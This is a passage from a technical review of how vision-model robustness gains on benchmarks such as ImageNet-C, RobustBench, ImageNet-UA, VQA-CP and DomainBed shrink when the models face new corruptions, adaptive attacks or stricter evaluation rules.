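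Stylized-ImageNet lost two-thirds of its gain even though its pictures look unlike any of the benchmark's corruptions, so visual similarity does not explain every loss. Mintun and colleagues suggest that Stylized-ImageNet mostly helps with fine-grained disturbances, which are less common in ImageNet-C-bar. If so, a method can suit a benchmark's mix of corruptions without imitating any of them.

### Ten types are a very small sample

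Three of the ten corruption types accounted for about 85% of the total improvement from DeepAugment with AugMix. The combination cut error by 33.7 points on blue noise, 31.0 on single-frequency noise and 15.0 on concentric sine waves. On the other seven types, the change ranged from a 0.5-point increase in error to a 3.8-point reduction.

These figures allow a rough calculation of how much the average depends on which types the benchmark contains. The ten gains have a mean of 9.4 points and a standard deviation of 12.9. If the types were a random sample, the standard error of the mean would be

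12.9 / √10 ≈ 4.1 points

and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 19 points. The sample of 50,000 photographs adds an uncertainty of only a few tenths of a point. Comparisons between methods are also imprecise. DeepAugment with AugMix beats AugMix alone by 4.1 points on ImageNet-C-bar, but the standard error of that lead, calculated in the same way, is 2.0.

This calculation is only a guide, because Mintun and colleagues chose the corruption types for their distance from ImageNet-C rather than at random. Nobody has defined the full population of corruptions that a random sample would represent.

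Small changes to the list of corruptions can alter the conclusions. Without blue noise and checkerboards, AutoAugment's average error would be 57.3% and Patch Gaussian's 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. Blue noise is also a questionable choice. Mintun and colleagues note that it resembles impulse noise, which is in ImageNet-C, and that their distance measure may have missed the similarity. Removing blue noise alone reduces the gain of DeepAugment with AugMix from 9.4 to 6.7 points and Patch Gaussian's from 1.1 to 0.3.

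They treat corruption types as a small test set, and their remedy follows from this. The augmentations used in training form an equally small training set, since several methods combine only about ten basic operations. With so little data, standard practice would require separate validation and test sets. For corruptions, this means tuning on one group and testing on another that looks different, even if both groups are applied to the same photographs.

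### Corruptions that overlap

Even 15 types provide less information than the number suggests if robustness to one brings robustness to several others. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured this directly. For any two corruptions, they trained one network on the first, an identical network on the second and a third on clean images only. They defined a network's robustness to a corruption as its accuracy on the corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. Write G(i,j) for the improvement in robustness to corruption j that comes from training on corruption i. The overlap score is then

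O = ½ × [G(1,2)/G(2,2) + G(2,1)/G(1,1)]

or zero if this comes out negative. A score of 1 means that training on either corruption protects equally well against both. In an invented example, training on noise raises robustness to noise by 0.50 and to blur by 0.10, while training on blur raises robustness to blur by 0.40 and to noise by 0.10. The overlap is ½ × (0.10/0.40 + 0.10/0.50), or about 0.23.

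The three noise corruptions in ImageNet-C overlapped strongly. The corruptions that damage fine texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) also overlapped, but less strongly. Two different network designs gave very similar results.

This seems to conflict with Geirhos and colleagues' finding that training on one kind of noise did not protect against another, but the experiments differed. They added uniform noise only to greyscale images whose contrast they had cut to 30%, and they trained their single-distortion networks without clean photographs. Laugros and colleagues left half of each training batch clean. Whether one kind of noise protects against another may therefore depend on the details of the noise and the training.

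Overlap between corruptions gives some abilities more weight in the average score. Laugros and colleagues compared published networks on the eight corruptions that overlap most (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) and on the other seven. They also modelled various new corruptions and found two that overlap with none of those in ImageNet-C. "Border" paints a plain frame around the image, and "obstruction" covers part of it with a plain square. The table shows corruption error, measured relative to AlexNet as in ImageNet-C, with the change from a standard ResNet-50 in brackets.

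| Network | Eight overlapping types | Other seven types | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 71 (−10) | 68 (−5) | 56 (+3) | 69 (+6) |
| AugMix | 66 (−15) | 65 (−8) | 50 (−3) | 63 (0) |
| ANT | 60 (−21) | 68 (−5) | 58 (+5) | 71 (+8) |
| DeepAugment | 59 (−22) | 63 (−10) | 60 (+7) | 72 (+9) |

All four methods improved more on the overlapping types. Laugros and colleagues attribute this directly to the benchmark's imbalance, because designers had used ImageNet-C to judge their methods. The standard network also had more room to improve on those types, but this accounts for only part of the difference. DeepAugment removed 27% of the standard network's corruption error on the overlapping types and 14% on the others.

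Three of the four methods did worse than the standard network on borders and obstructions. Laugros and colleagues chose these two corruptions for their lack of overlap, so the result shows that a good ImageNet-C score can come with new weaknesses, but not how often this happens. They recommend adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it does not overlap with those already there.

### What recent papers hold out

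Researchers still differ on what counts as an unseen corruption. Pogoncheff and Beyeler's *BIRD* (2025) transfers robustness from a small "teacher" network to a "student" trained only on clean images. It trained the teachers on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and used the four extra types as held-out tests. This reverses the roles Hendrycks and Dietterich intended for the two sets, and the extra types look much like the original 15.

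The comparison between ways of passing on robustness is still useful because the competing methods were given the same test. When the teacher was trained on CIFAR-10 and the student on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, *BIRD*'s method raised average accuracy by 4.5 points. But this gain is evidence of robustness to corruptions similar to the teacher's, and may not hold for very different ones.

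*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) tests five augmentation methods on both CIFAR-10-C and the dissimilar corruptions of CIFAR-10-C-bar, but its results are hard to interpret. Ordinary training gave 30.54% error on the first benchmark and 8.13% on the second, whereas Mintun and colleagues had matched the two at about 27%. PixMix had only 1.05% error on the supposedly corrupted images, lower than the 1.6% that the best network in Recht and colleagues' study had on clean ones. The images or the scoring must differ from the original benchmark, so these figures cannot show how much of a gain on CIFAR-10-C carries over to CIFAR-10-C-bar.

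Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, provide a more informative comparison. They argue that a network's first layers become robust early in training and later lose some of this robustness. One of their two remedies freezes these layers early, and the other resets them to an earlier state and trains them very slowly. They combined each remedy with five existing training methods, including AugMix and AutoAugment, and scored all ten combinations on four benchmarks. The averages below come from their published results.

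| Benchmark | Difference from ImageNet-C | Average fall in mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | None | 2.69 |
| ImageNetV2-C | New photographs, same corruptions | 2.09 |
| ImageNet-3DCC | Corruptions that take account of depth in the scene | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-C-bar | Dissimilar corruptions | −0.25 (a slight rise) |

Most of the improvement carried over to new photographs, but almost none to new corruptions. Testing on new photographs alone would therefore not have revealed the problem. Nine of the ten combinations also lost about two points of accuracy on clean images, which may have cancelled out a small real improvement on the new corruptions.

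Yang and colleagues report that both remedies reduce the average error over the four benchmarks for every training method. Two of the four benchmarks use ImageNet-C's corruptions, so those corruptions carry half the weight in that average.

The remedies add no altered images to the training data, so visual similarity cannot explain why they work better on ImageNet-C. Yang and colleagues found that the remedies mainly reduce errors caused by fine-grained disturbances, which fits Mintun and colleagues' explanation for Stylized-ImageNet.

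The remedies did better on some networks trained without the additional methods. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, resetting the early layers of a WideResNet-50 lowered its mean corruption error by 16.5 points on the original corruptions and 6.1 on the dissimilar ones. Freezing the early layers of MambaOut, another network design, helped more on the dissimilar corruptions (3.9 points) than on the original ones (2.8). Without results on the dissimilar corruptions, readers could not have told these cases apart.

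### What broad augmentation keeps

Some of the progress on ImageNet-C carried over to other corruptions. AugMix and DeepAugment each kept more than half of their gain on corruptions chosen to be dissimilar to the benchmark's. Mintun and colleagues ran the same kind of test on CIFAR-10, where AugMix kept 11.1 of its 15.9 points of gain and AutoAugment kept 6.1 of 7.6. Patch Gaussian, a narrower method, kept 3.3 of 10.0. It cut error on blue noise from 42.9% to 9.0%, but raised error on chromatic aberration, a lens fault that causes coloured fringes, from 42.9% to 59.5%.

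Mintun and colleagues explain that training on a wide range of alterations helps because a network that learns to ignore one alteration also copes with others that look similar, and needs only a few examples of each. In their experiment with AugMix, about 1,000 randomly selected alterations worked as well as the method's full range, which would normally supply about five million during training. Selecting those closest to the test corruptions added only about one point. A developer can therefore include many different alterations with only a few examples of each, and each addition makes it more likely that an unforeseen corruption will resemble something in the training data.

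Training on a broad range of augmentations can compete with training that uses examples of the benchmark's corruptions. Calian and colleagues describe a method by Wong and Kolter that learned to generate corruptions from examples of some of the corruption types in CIFAR-10-C. Classifiers trained with this method had an average error of 9.5% to 9.7% on that benchmark. In Calian and colleagues' experiments, AugMix with DeepAugment reached 7.99% without training on any of the benchmark's corruptions.

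## Testing adversarial defences on attacks they were not built for

Adversarial benchmarks search for alterations that make a network fail, instead of applying random corruptions. A high score can mislead in two ways. The search may miss damaging alterations that the threat model allows, and a better search will then break the same network with changes of the same size. Or the network may resist everything the threat model allows but fail against other changes, such as a slight warping of the image.

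### Why early defences looked strong

A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every alteration the threat model allows. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so researchers run an attack and count the images on which the attack fails. This gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might have succeeded on more images.

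Most attacks use the gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each pixel value affects the network's error, and take many small steps in the direction that increases the error. Croce and Hein (2020) report in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* that evaluations often overrated defences because researchers had tuned their attacks badly or because the defence masked its gradient. For example, a network that first rounds pixel values coarsely has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the attack has no direction to follow, although small changes to the image may still fool the network.

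Croce and Hein combined four attacks that need no tuning into one test, AutoAttack:

1. A gradient attack tries to increase the network's usual training error and adjusts its own step size.
2. The same search runs with a different measure of error, which stays the same if the network's outputs are all scaled up or down.
3. An attack called FAB looks for the smallest change that turns the label into a chosen wrong one.
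4. Square Attack ignores the gradient and tries random changes, using only the network's outputs.

Each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail.

### RobustBench and its safeguards

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. In its largest category, the attacker knows everything about a CIFAR-10 network and may shift each colour value by up to 8/255. In its retests, several published defences were far weaker than their papers had reported. K-winners-take-all had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% but scored 18.50% under AutoAttack. Two other defences, published at major conferences in 2019 and 2020, scored below 0.3%.

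Developers could also overfit to AutoAttack by keeping design changes that happen to hinder its four searches. Croce and colleagues guard against this by excluding networks whose gradient is generally zero, networks that make random choices, and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each image. Such designs often block standard attacks without making the network much more robust.

AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it should rarely succeed where the gradient attacks failed unless the gradient is misleading. Against k-winners-take-all, Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 points, and running it from 30 random starts brought robust accuracy down to 7.40%.

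Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence. For each defence, the leaderboard shows the lowest known score next to the score under AutoAttack.

People who design attacks can overfit too. For years they tested new attacks on the same two well-known defended networks. On one of these, the best attack beat the second best by only 0.03 points, so Croce and colleagues published a large collection of networks for testing attacks more broadly.

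### The leaderboard in 2026

In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended networks in this category. The best known robust accuracy was 44.04% for an adversarially trained network published in 2018, 59.53% for the best entry from 2019, 65.87% for the best from 2020 and 73.71% for the leader, which dates from 2024. No reported attack has reduced the leader's accuracy below 73.71%.

Adaptive attacks have overturned some smaller gains. In each of the four cases in the table, developers added a component to a network already on the leaderboard. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal values, and the neural ODE block replaces part of the network with a differential equation. The third row comes from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard.

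| Added component | Original network | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the current leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, on a CIFAR-100 network | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, on a 2021 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Every component appeared to help under AutoAttack, but after the adaptive attacks every network scored lower than it had without the component. The attack on MeanSparse replaces the component with a smoother approximation when it calculates the gradient. The attack on the neural ODE network uses altered images computed on the original network.

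RobustBench's automatic warning flagged the neural ODE network but not the three MeanSparse networks, so the outside evaluations were essential. Other entries that nobody has attacked individually may also have inflated scores. The risk seems smaller for plain adversarially trained networks, since extra attacks have typically lowered their scores by only a few hundredths of a point.

The leaderboard has no defence newer than 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the same network first. Existing methods may have reached a limit, or researchers may have stopped submitting. Corrections also spread slowly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the first MeanSparse network as the most robust, at 75.28%, although the leaderboard already showed the lower figure.

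Bunzel is mainly concerned that these defences reduce accuracy on clean images. The 98 networks average 87.49% clean accuracy, about 7.6 points less than undefended networks of the same or similar design. The ten most robust networks average 93.65%, while the best undefended classifier reaches 99.5%.

### The dispute over the standard attack size

Even a perfect search would test only the alterations in the threat model. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that the usual CIFAR-10 setting is unrealistic because changes of 8/255 are large enough for a simple program to detect.

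Their detector breaks an image down into patterns of different frequencies, then uses a standard classifier to decide whether someone has altered it. They measure an attack's practical success as

success under defence = share of images that fool the network × share of those that the detector misses

AutoAttack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on every image, but one version of the detector caught all the altered images. Two older attacks, designed to find the smallest change that fools the network, succeeded just as often, and the same detector missed 43% and 53% of their images. On ImageNet pictures, the detector missed 11% of AutoAttack's images at 32 by 32 pixels and 4% at 64 by 64, so Lorenz and colleagues doubt that CIFAR-10 results apply to larger images.

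The detector had learned from examples of each attack, and none of the attacks tried to evade it. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for changes that fool both programs. The detector also raised false alarms on clean images. Its published scores imply a rate of about 8% if the test included as many clean images as altered ones. The experiment therefore supports the claim that this setting differs from many practical ones, but does not show that a detector would make robust networks unnecessary.

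Croce and colleagues defend a fixed threat model mainly because it makes results comparable. If each team chose its own attack size, readers could not tell a better defence from an easier test. Croce and colleagues use attack sizes that are established in the literature and small enough to leave the correct label unchanged. They regard resistance to these attacks as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use.

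These positions are compatible. A fixed test can rank defences fairly for one kind of attack without showing how they would cope with another.

### Training harder against one attack

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how well adversarial defences work outside the usual threat model. They adversarially trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, and tested them against eight attacks.

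Two of the attacks are standard. L-infinity limits the largest change to any single pixel value, as RobustBench's main category does. L2 limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can alter a few pixels heavily or many slightly. The other six serve as unforeseen attacks. L1 limits the sum of the absolute changes, Elastic warps the image, and JPEG alters the image's compressed form. Fog and Snow add artificial weather, and Gabor overlays striped noise. Each attack adjusts its changes to make the network fail. Snow, for example, tunes the intensity and direction of its flakes, which makes it more harmful than random snowfall.

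Some attacks are stronger than others, so Kang and colleagues compare each network with one that had trained for the attack in question. Write Acc(A,ε) for a network's accuracy under attack A at size ε. Write ATA(A,ε) for the best accuracy that any network achieved after adversarial training against A itself. The unforeseen adversarial robustness, or UAR, combines six attack sizes:

UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A,ε₁) + … + Acc(A,ε₆)] / [ATA(A,ε₁) + … + ATA(A,ε₆)]

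Suppose a network's six accuracies add up to 210% and those of the specially trained networks to 375%. Its UAR is then 100 × 210/375 = 56. The mean over the unforeseen attacks is

mUAR = [UAR(L1) + UAR(Elastic) + UAR(JPEG) + UAR(Fog) + UAR(Snow) + UAR(Gabor)] / 6

Testing at several attack strengths matters because a defence can look effective against weak versions of an attack but fail against stronger ones. For example, a network trained against L2 attacks resisted slight warping but not strong warping.

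The table gives results for the 100-class subset of ImageNet. Larger sizes mean training against stronger attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR against L-infinity | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, size 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| L-infinity, size 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| L-infinity, size 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, size 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
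| L-infinity, size 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, size 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, size 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| L2, size 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L2, size 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |

Up to size 4, L-infinity training improves both robustness to the L-infinity attack and mUAR. From size 4 to size 16, L-infinity robustness rises by another 17 points while mUAR falls by 4.8. A developer who saw only the L-infinity score would choose size 16, although size 4 gives better protection against unforeseen attacks and higher accuracy on clean images. Kang and colleagues conclude that strong L-infinity training fits that attack at the expense of others.

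The L2 results count against the explanation that mUAR fell because clean accuracy did, with networks that mislabel more clean images also mislabelling more altered ones. When the size used in L2 training rises from 1,200 to 4,800, clean accuracy falls by 14 points, but mUAR rises by nearly four.

The training still helps against unforeseen attacks. Even the size-32 network had more than twice the mUAR of an ordinary one. But no network in these comparisons exceeded an mUAR of 51, whereas networks trained on a given attack scored above 80 against it, often above 90. Training on L-infinity and L2 together took twice the computation of L2 training and raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9.

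Some methods improved mUAR without adversarial training. AugMix raised the score of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2, while Patch Gaussian raised it only to 16.2. AugMix also outperformed Patch Gaussian on dissimilar corruptions.

### Eighteen new attacks

In a 2023 revision of the same paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark, ImageNet-UA, for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They supply 19 attacks and count 18 as new, although several of those were in the 2019 version. Eight form the main test: JPEG, Elastic, Snow, Gabor, Wood (rings like wood grain), Glitch (shifted bands of colour), Kaleidoscope (coloured polygons) and Pixel (uneven pixelation). Developers may use the other 11 for tuning. The researchers also checked with human viewers that the altered pictures were still recognisable.

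The new score, UA2, is simply the average accuracy over the eight attacks at a medium strength:

UA2 = [Acc(A₁) + … + Acc(A₈)] / 8

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under L-infinity attack (4/255) | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
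| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ViT-base, L-infinity | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, ordinary | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

Across all the networks tested, resistance to L-infinity attacks correlates with UA2, but a network can do well on one and badly on the other. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern network without adversarial training, fails on every image under the L-infinity attack but has nearly twice the UA2 of the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50. DINOv2, which was pretrained on a very large collection of unlabelled images, has the highest UA2. The networks differ in size, design and training data, so the table does not show which of these helped most.

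Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as a stronger baseline than L-infinity training, but that recommendation depends heavily on one attack. Under the JPEG attack, the L2-trained ResNet-50 labels 39.7% of images correctly, compared with 6.9% for the L-infinity-trained one. Over the other seven attacks, the L2-trained model averages 10.2% and the L-infinity-trained one 10.4%. As with corruptions, which method appears better can depend on the few test types a benchmark includes.

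In the revision, UA2 rose steadily as L-infinity training strengthened from 2/255 to 8/255, without the fall that Kang and colleagues saw under strong L-infinity training. But Kaufmann and colleagues report no L-infinity training on ImageNet beyond 8/255, and in the earlier study mUAR had levelled off but not yet fallen by size 8.

Combining methods gave larger improvements. On CIFAR-10, L-infinity training at 4/255 reached a UA2 of 37.3%, and PixMix, an augmentation that blends complex patterns into images, reached 15.0%. Together they reached 45.1%. On a 100-class test, perceptual adversarial training, which limits alterations by an estimate of how different they look to people, scored 26.2%, against 22.6% for the best standard adversarial training. Adding a penalty for variation in the network's internal features raised the perceptual method's score to 29.5%.

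Kaufmann and colleagues report that a method for training against several pixel-based limits raised UA2 on CIFAR-10 from 21.4% to 51.1%. This gain is probably too large as well, because ordinary L2 training of the same network design scores 45.8% elsewhere in the paper, which would leave an improvement of about five points.

Defences built for corruptions offered little protection against unforeseen attacks. DeepAugment with AugMix, the strongest augmentation in Mintun and colleagues' comparison, raised a ResNet-50's UA2 only from 1.0% to 1.8%.

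### Leaderboard networks on new attacks and new images

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest retest of published defences. It evaluated 706 robust networks, 187 of them from RobustBench or other published work, and changed either the images or the attack.

The study's first test applied the usual attack to differently collected photographs, such as those in CIFAR-10.1, and to images with the 15 standard corruptions. The second kept the original images and used six other attacks: a stronger L-infinity attack, an L2 attack, two attacks limited by perceptual distance (PPGD and LPA), one that shifts colours (ReColor) and one that warps the image (StAdv). Because the study needed so many evaluations, it replaced AutoAttack with a method that is about 32 times faster and gives similar results.

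For the CIFAR-10 networks built to resist L-infinity attacks, robust accuracy fell by 18 points on average in both tests. The table shows five of these defences, all variants of adversarial training. The combined rank uses the average of the two new tests.

| Defence | Usual attack | Changed images | Unseen attacks | Usual rank | Combined rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES (2019) | 52.6% | 31.6% | 26.5% | 76 | 99 |
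| Hypersphere embedding (2020) | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% | 70 | 3 |
| Helper-based training (2022) | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 22 | 57 |
| Better diffusion models (2023) | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% | 1 | 2 |
| Adaptive smoothing (2023) | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 2 | 1 |

Robust accuracy against the usual attack rose by 18.1 points between TRADES and the top-ranked 2023 defence, which trains on 50 million generated images. It rose by 12.8 points on changed images and by 9.3 points against unseen attacks, so more than two-thirds of the leaderboard gain carried over to changed images and about half to unseen attacks.

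Li and colleagues point out that the more robust networks lose more points in the new tests, which they describe as diminishing returns. The proportional loss is about the same, however. TRADES keeps 50% of its robust accuracy under unseen attacks and 60% on changed images, while the 2023 defence keeps 51% and 63%. If four years of competition had increasingly fitted defences to the usual attack, the 2023 defence should have kept a smaller share than TRADES. This comparison covers only two defences, and the others in the table vary widely.

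The average over unseen attacks also hides large differences between them. When robustness to the usual attack is used to predict robustness to attacks with other pixel-based limits, the R² is above 0.7, meaning that a straight line explains more than 70% of the variation among networks. For LPA and for StAdv, which warps the image, the R² on CIFAR-10 is close to zero. A developer who improves a network's leaderboard score should therefore expect it to resist somewhat larger pixel changes better, but not to resist warping better.

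Li and colleagues consider earlier evidence too narrow to support general predictions. RobustBench found a similar linear relationship on changed images, but it covered only 39 networks and three kinds of shift.

Helper-based training fell from 22nd to 57th in the ranking, largely because its robustness dropped by 46 points when the images also had Gaussian noise, compared with nine points for the average network. Hypersphere embedding, which rescales a network's internal values to a common length, rose from 70th to third because of its results on unseen attacks. Some of that rise could come from weak attacks, since each unseen attack runs a single search, while AutoAttack combines four attacks. An adaptive attack would help to show whether it did.

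Li and colleagues also extended their fitted lines to a hypothetical network with perfect robustness to the usual attack. The lines predict robust accuracy of 66% on changed images and 52% under unseen attacks for CIFAR-10, and 43% and 52% for ImageNet. These forecasts go well beyond the data, since the best CIFAR-10 network had reached only 71% against the usual attack. They also assume that developers keep using similar methods. Hypersphere embedding already exceeds the line for unseen attacks by about 16 points.

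Resistance to corruptions did not carry over to attacks either. CARD-Deck, then first on RobustBench's corruption leaderboard, correctly labelled 83.5% of the changed images without an attack, but its robust accuracy was 1.0% even on the original images.

*Auto-ART* (2026) retested ten networks from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard and reported a worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points when the attacks spanned several norms, such as L-infinity and L2.

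### How unforeseen attacks become foreseen

Once researchers publish a list of unforeseen attacks, later developers know what to expect. Kang and colleagues advised against adversarial training on their six attacks, and Kaufmann and colleagues forbid defenders to use the main test's eight attacks. Neither rule stops a developer from trying many permitted methods and keeping the one with the best score, which would gradually favour methods that suit those attacks. Four of the eight attacks in the 2023 test (JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor) had been public since 2019.

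Whether an attack is unforeseen also depends on the defence. Li and colleagues tested a network with perceptual adversarial training against four attacks (PPGD, LPA, ReColor and StAdv). Its average robust accuracy was 48.4%, compared with 19.1% for a smaller network with standard L-infinity training. But PPGD and LPA limit their changes by perceptual distance, as perceptual adversarial training does, so two of the four attacks were not unforeseen for the first network.

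## Published methods re-run under stricter rules

Some researchers have tested finished networks on new corruptions or attacks. Others have repeated the development of published methods under stricter rules. They tuned the methods again with equal effort, withheld the test labels, or altered the test, and then checked how much of each reported gain remained. A gain that disappears under such rules may have come from knowledge of the test or from uneven tuning.

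### VQA-CP and a test with a known construction

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it and picks an answer from a list of more than a thousand. Models can often guess the answer without using the photograph, because most questions that begin "Is there a", for example, have the answer "yes". The VQA-CP benchmark (for "changing priors") penalises such guessing. Its creators sorted the questions in an existing dataset, VQA v2, into 65 types by their opening words, grouped them by type and answer, and assigned each group at random to training or test. An answer that is common for a question type in training therefore tends to be rare in the test, and vice versa.

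Scores on VQA-CP rose steadily, but Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, traced much of the rise to three habits:

- Most methods relied on the known reversal, for example by discouraging whatever answer the question alone suggested. One even used the question-type labels from which the creators had built the split.
- VQA-CP has no official validation set, so almost everyone selected models on the test set.
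- To show that a method still worked on ordinary questions, developers retrained it on VQA v2. The answers there are more balanced, so a method that reverses common answers does little harm.

Teney and colleagues built deliberately useless baselines to show how far these habits could raise a score. One ignores both the photograph and the content of the question. It takes the frequency of each training answer for that question type, inverts the frequencies, and guesses at random in those inverted proportions. Suppose 90% of the training answers for one question type are "yes" and 90% of the test answers are "no". This baseline answers "no" 90% of the time and is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time.

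Another baseline takes a standard trained model and rules out its top answer. A third also trains the model on questions paired with random photographs and penalises it for answering those correctly, with a weight that sets the strength of the penalty. The "ordinary questions" in the table are 8,000 questions that Teney and colleagues held out from the VQA-CP training set.

| Method | Ordinary questions | VQA-CP test, all | Yes/no | Number | Other |
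|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 64.7% | 38.8% | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% |
| Learned-Mixin+H, the best published | Not reported | 52.0% | 72.6% | 31.1% | 47.0% |
| Inverted random guessing | 24.4% | 31.8% | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| Standard model, favourite answer forbidden | 30.9% | 40.6% | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% |
| Random photographs, weight 5 | 59.3% | 51.2% | 75.1% | 24.3% | 46.0% |
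| Random photographs, weight 12 | 54.2% | 55.4% | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% |

Random guessing beat every published method on yes/no and number questions. Training with random photographs at weight 12 beat the best published overall score by 3.4 points. This method scored 16.6 points higher than the standard model, but only a quarter of a point higher on the "other" questions, which are hard to guess, and 10.5 points lower on ordinary questions. The usual check is to retrain the method on VQA v2, where it lost only 2.7 points, so that check would have hidden most of the loss on ordinary questions.

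Teney and colleagues chose the weight and the stopping point on the test set, copying the practice they criticise, so their 55.4% score is itself inflated. They call the case an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. They see signs of real progress at weight 5, which gained two points on the "other" questions with a smaller loss elsewhere.

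Teney and colleagues also explain why test-set selection does more harm here than on an ordinary benchmark, where the gain can be as small as the tenth of a point measured on CIFAR-10. When the test data differ from the training data, the best settings for each may be very different, and a developer can learn from the test scores which way the data have shifted. They recommend scoring the same trained model on both kinds of data and judging methods by the "other" questions.

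### Ordinary training in DomainBed

In domain generalisation, a model is trained on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and tested on an unseen one, such as sketches. Specialised methods are meant to make the network rely on features that work in every training domain. The ordinary alternative, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the training domains and minimises the average error.

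Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ERM with eight specialised methods. Their test suite, DomainBed, contains seven datasets. Two are altered versions of the MNIST digits, one with rotated digits and one with coloured ones. The other five contain natural images or drawings, including PACS, with its paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches, and Terra Incognita, with wildlife pictures from cameras in different places. Every method went through the same procedure:

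1. Hide one domain for testing and train on the others.
2. Draw 20 random configurations of the method's hyperparameters and train a network with each.
3. Select one of the 20 networks by a stated rule.
4. Repeat everything three times with new configurations, starting weights and data splits.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks for their comparison. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) beat the best earlier published result on all four datasets where they compared the two, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS and by 67.5% to 65.5% on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects. That comparison favours ERM, because they used a larger network and stronger augmentation than most earlier work. In a fairer test, they used the same network and augmentation for every method. With selection on data from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets and the specialised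 methods averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection rule. In the published version of the paper, they extend the comparison to fourteen algorithms and report the same one-point limit.

### Why a method needs a rule for model selection

A developer who trains 20 networks has to pick one, but under distribution shift no validation set resembles the test set. The choice strongly affects results on the coloured digits, a dataset in which the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from one domain to another. A network that relies on colour therefore fails on the hidden domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a specialised method that looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same across domains.

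| Rule for choosing among the 20 networks | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Best on held-out data from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Best average when each training domain in turn is left out | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Best on labelled data from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM is level with ERM when the settings for both are chosen on the training domains, and 11.7 points ahead when they are chosen on the test domain. A paper that chose IRM's settings on the test domain but ERM's on the training domains would report an improvement of 18.2 points, of which 6.5 would come from the unequal rules. Readers could not detect this if the paper listed only the final settings.

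Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalisation method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its settings. Choosing them on the training domains makes sense if the unseen domain resembles those domains. Leaving out one training domain at a time is reasonable if the training and test domains are all drawn from a larger population of domains. Choosing settings on the test domain needs labels that nobody would have in practice, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept the results as valid benchmark results. They include them to show what a better selection rule might achieve, and limit each method to 20 evaluations on the test domain.

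### What an equal search can miss

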